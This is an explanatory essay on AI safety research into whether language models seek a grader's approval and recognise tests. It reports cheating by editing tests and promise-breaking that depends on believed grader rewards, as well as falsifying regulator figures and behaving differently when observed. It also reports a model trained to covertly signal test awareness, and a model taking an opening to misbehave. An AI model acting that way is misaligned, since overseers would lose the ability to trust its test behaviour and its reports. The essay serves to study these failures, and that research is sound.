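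Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can make capable models suspect a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through further training, using about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred, but not how any model responded.

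They began with points of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use double marks:

grader gap = rate(grader: double, users: single) − rate(grader: single, users: double)

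The gap is 0 if neither preference affects the model's behavior, 1 if the model always follows the grader, and −1 if it always follows users. To compare tasks, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and the models attributed it to other parties too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

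To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader against users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the method's worst failure still came on the comparison that matters most for telling the two motives apart.

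A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one point of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had picked up the cheating less strongly than gpt-oss-120b.

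### Promises that depend on the grader

The main experiment used four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less from earlier to later snapshots, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

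Højmark and colleagues then turned from style to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish its work. This is how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

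The difference grew from 16 percentage points in the early snapshot to 78 in the late one. An observer who saw the late snapshot only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its word 91% of the time. In a second task, which pressured the model to falsify figures in a report to a regulator, the difference was also small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

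These results are good evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, but they come from one training run of one model, and mostly from short tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended belief. After training on either set of documents, the early snapshot broke its promise much less often than before, and the researchers suspect that training on so many documents about honesty had made it more honest in general. That can't explain why the gap grew, but it means the individual percentages don't reliably show how the original models behaved.

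A gap near zero would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a small gap in a new model might mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed. More capable models may also come to recognise implanted beliefs as implanted. Even a large gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It may want approval for its own sake, or, like the smile-producing AI, it may want to avoid being changed. Models with these two motives could behave very differently once the grader lost its power over them.

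### How often do language models recognise a test?

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 89%, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones.

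Small choices in the method affect these figures. A set of questions that worked well for one model underestimated others by up to eight percentage points. When six models judged real conversations from each of the six, all of them rated those involving Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so such a score partly measures a reaction to style. The scores also show only what a model can do when someone asks it, and it might never raise the question by itself.

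Researchers therefore also count how often models bring up the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. The rates are often low. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. But a low rate can mean that the model doesn't recognise tests or that it doesn't mention them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute in which the two measures moved in opposite directions:

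| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An observer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests far less often.

Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that it had recognized a test without saying so. To be able to check their results, they trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. When told that it was not in a test, the model added the sign to fewer than 1% of replies. When told only that it belonged to a family of models with this habit, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but to only 5.0%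 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

The researchers then tried three kinds of method to predict the sign from the model's internal activity. The best had a median score of 72% over four sets of prompts, on the same scale as Li and colleagues' scores, and did no better than chance on one of them. The sign itself may be partly responsible for these results. Before the training, the model had remarked in 14.0% of its HarmBench replies that someone seemed to be testing it, so the sign probably misses some of what the model recognises.

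### Recognising a test without acting on it

None of these figures shows that a model behaves differently in tests. The sincere robot can see the camera light, just as the imitator can, but it goes to the parcel whether or not the light is on. To find out whether recognizing a test affects behavior, researchers have to vary whether the agent recognizes the test, keep the task the same, and compare the moves.

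In several such experiments the moves did change:

- *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence to say that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model that the researchers tried this on.
- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the evaluation, and less common when they added it.
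- *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes shifting models towards or away from awareness by altering their internal activity. This affected their behaviour on safety tasks, but differently in different models. Models that recognise a test may even comply *more* readily with harmful requests, if they think that nothing real will follow.

By contrast, Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added or removed remarks about evaluation in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. That may show that recognising a test made little difference, or that its effect didn't depend on the remarks. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use a certain coding convention more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers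 removed every remark about tests that they could detect, the difference in behaviour was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, the result shows that such a difference is possible but not that it is common.

Anthropic has found cases in which a model seemed to recognise a test, and in some of them it didn't use that knowledge to look good. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In a simulated friendship lasting many months, a user had become heavily dependent on the model. The model declined to make the user's major decisions and kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool's readings described the conversation as an exercise for scoring.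 In other cases, the readings suggested that the model thought the situation was fake and that someone was giving it an opening to misbehave. It took the opening, which a model trying to pass would be unlikely to do. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic had selected them because they looked concerning, so they don't show how often either behaviour occurs.

So the objection is right that recognising a test is not evidence of imitation, and even a change in behaviour isn't conclusive evidence. If the sincere robot can tell that the parcel in a test is an empty box, it has no reason to fetch the box, and it will behave differently in tests because it cares about real parcels. A sentence announcing an evaluation may also work partly as a request to be careful, which would change what a model tries to do as well as what it believes.

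But the objection doesn't make tests that the agent recognises any more informative. Good behaviour in them is consistent with both robots, so the observer needs some other reason to think that the agent would do the same unobserved. For this reason, Anthropic declined to report the full results of testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios as tests and might behave differently in a real emergency.
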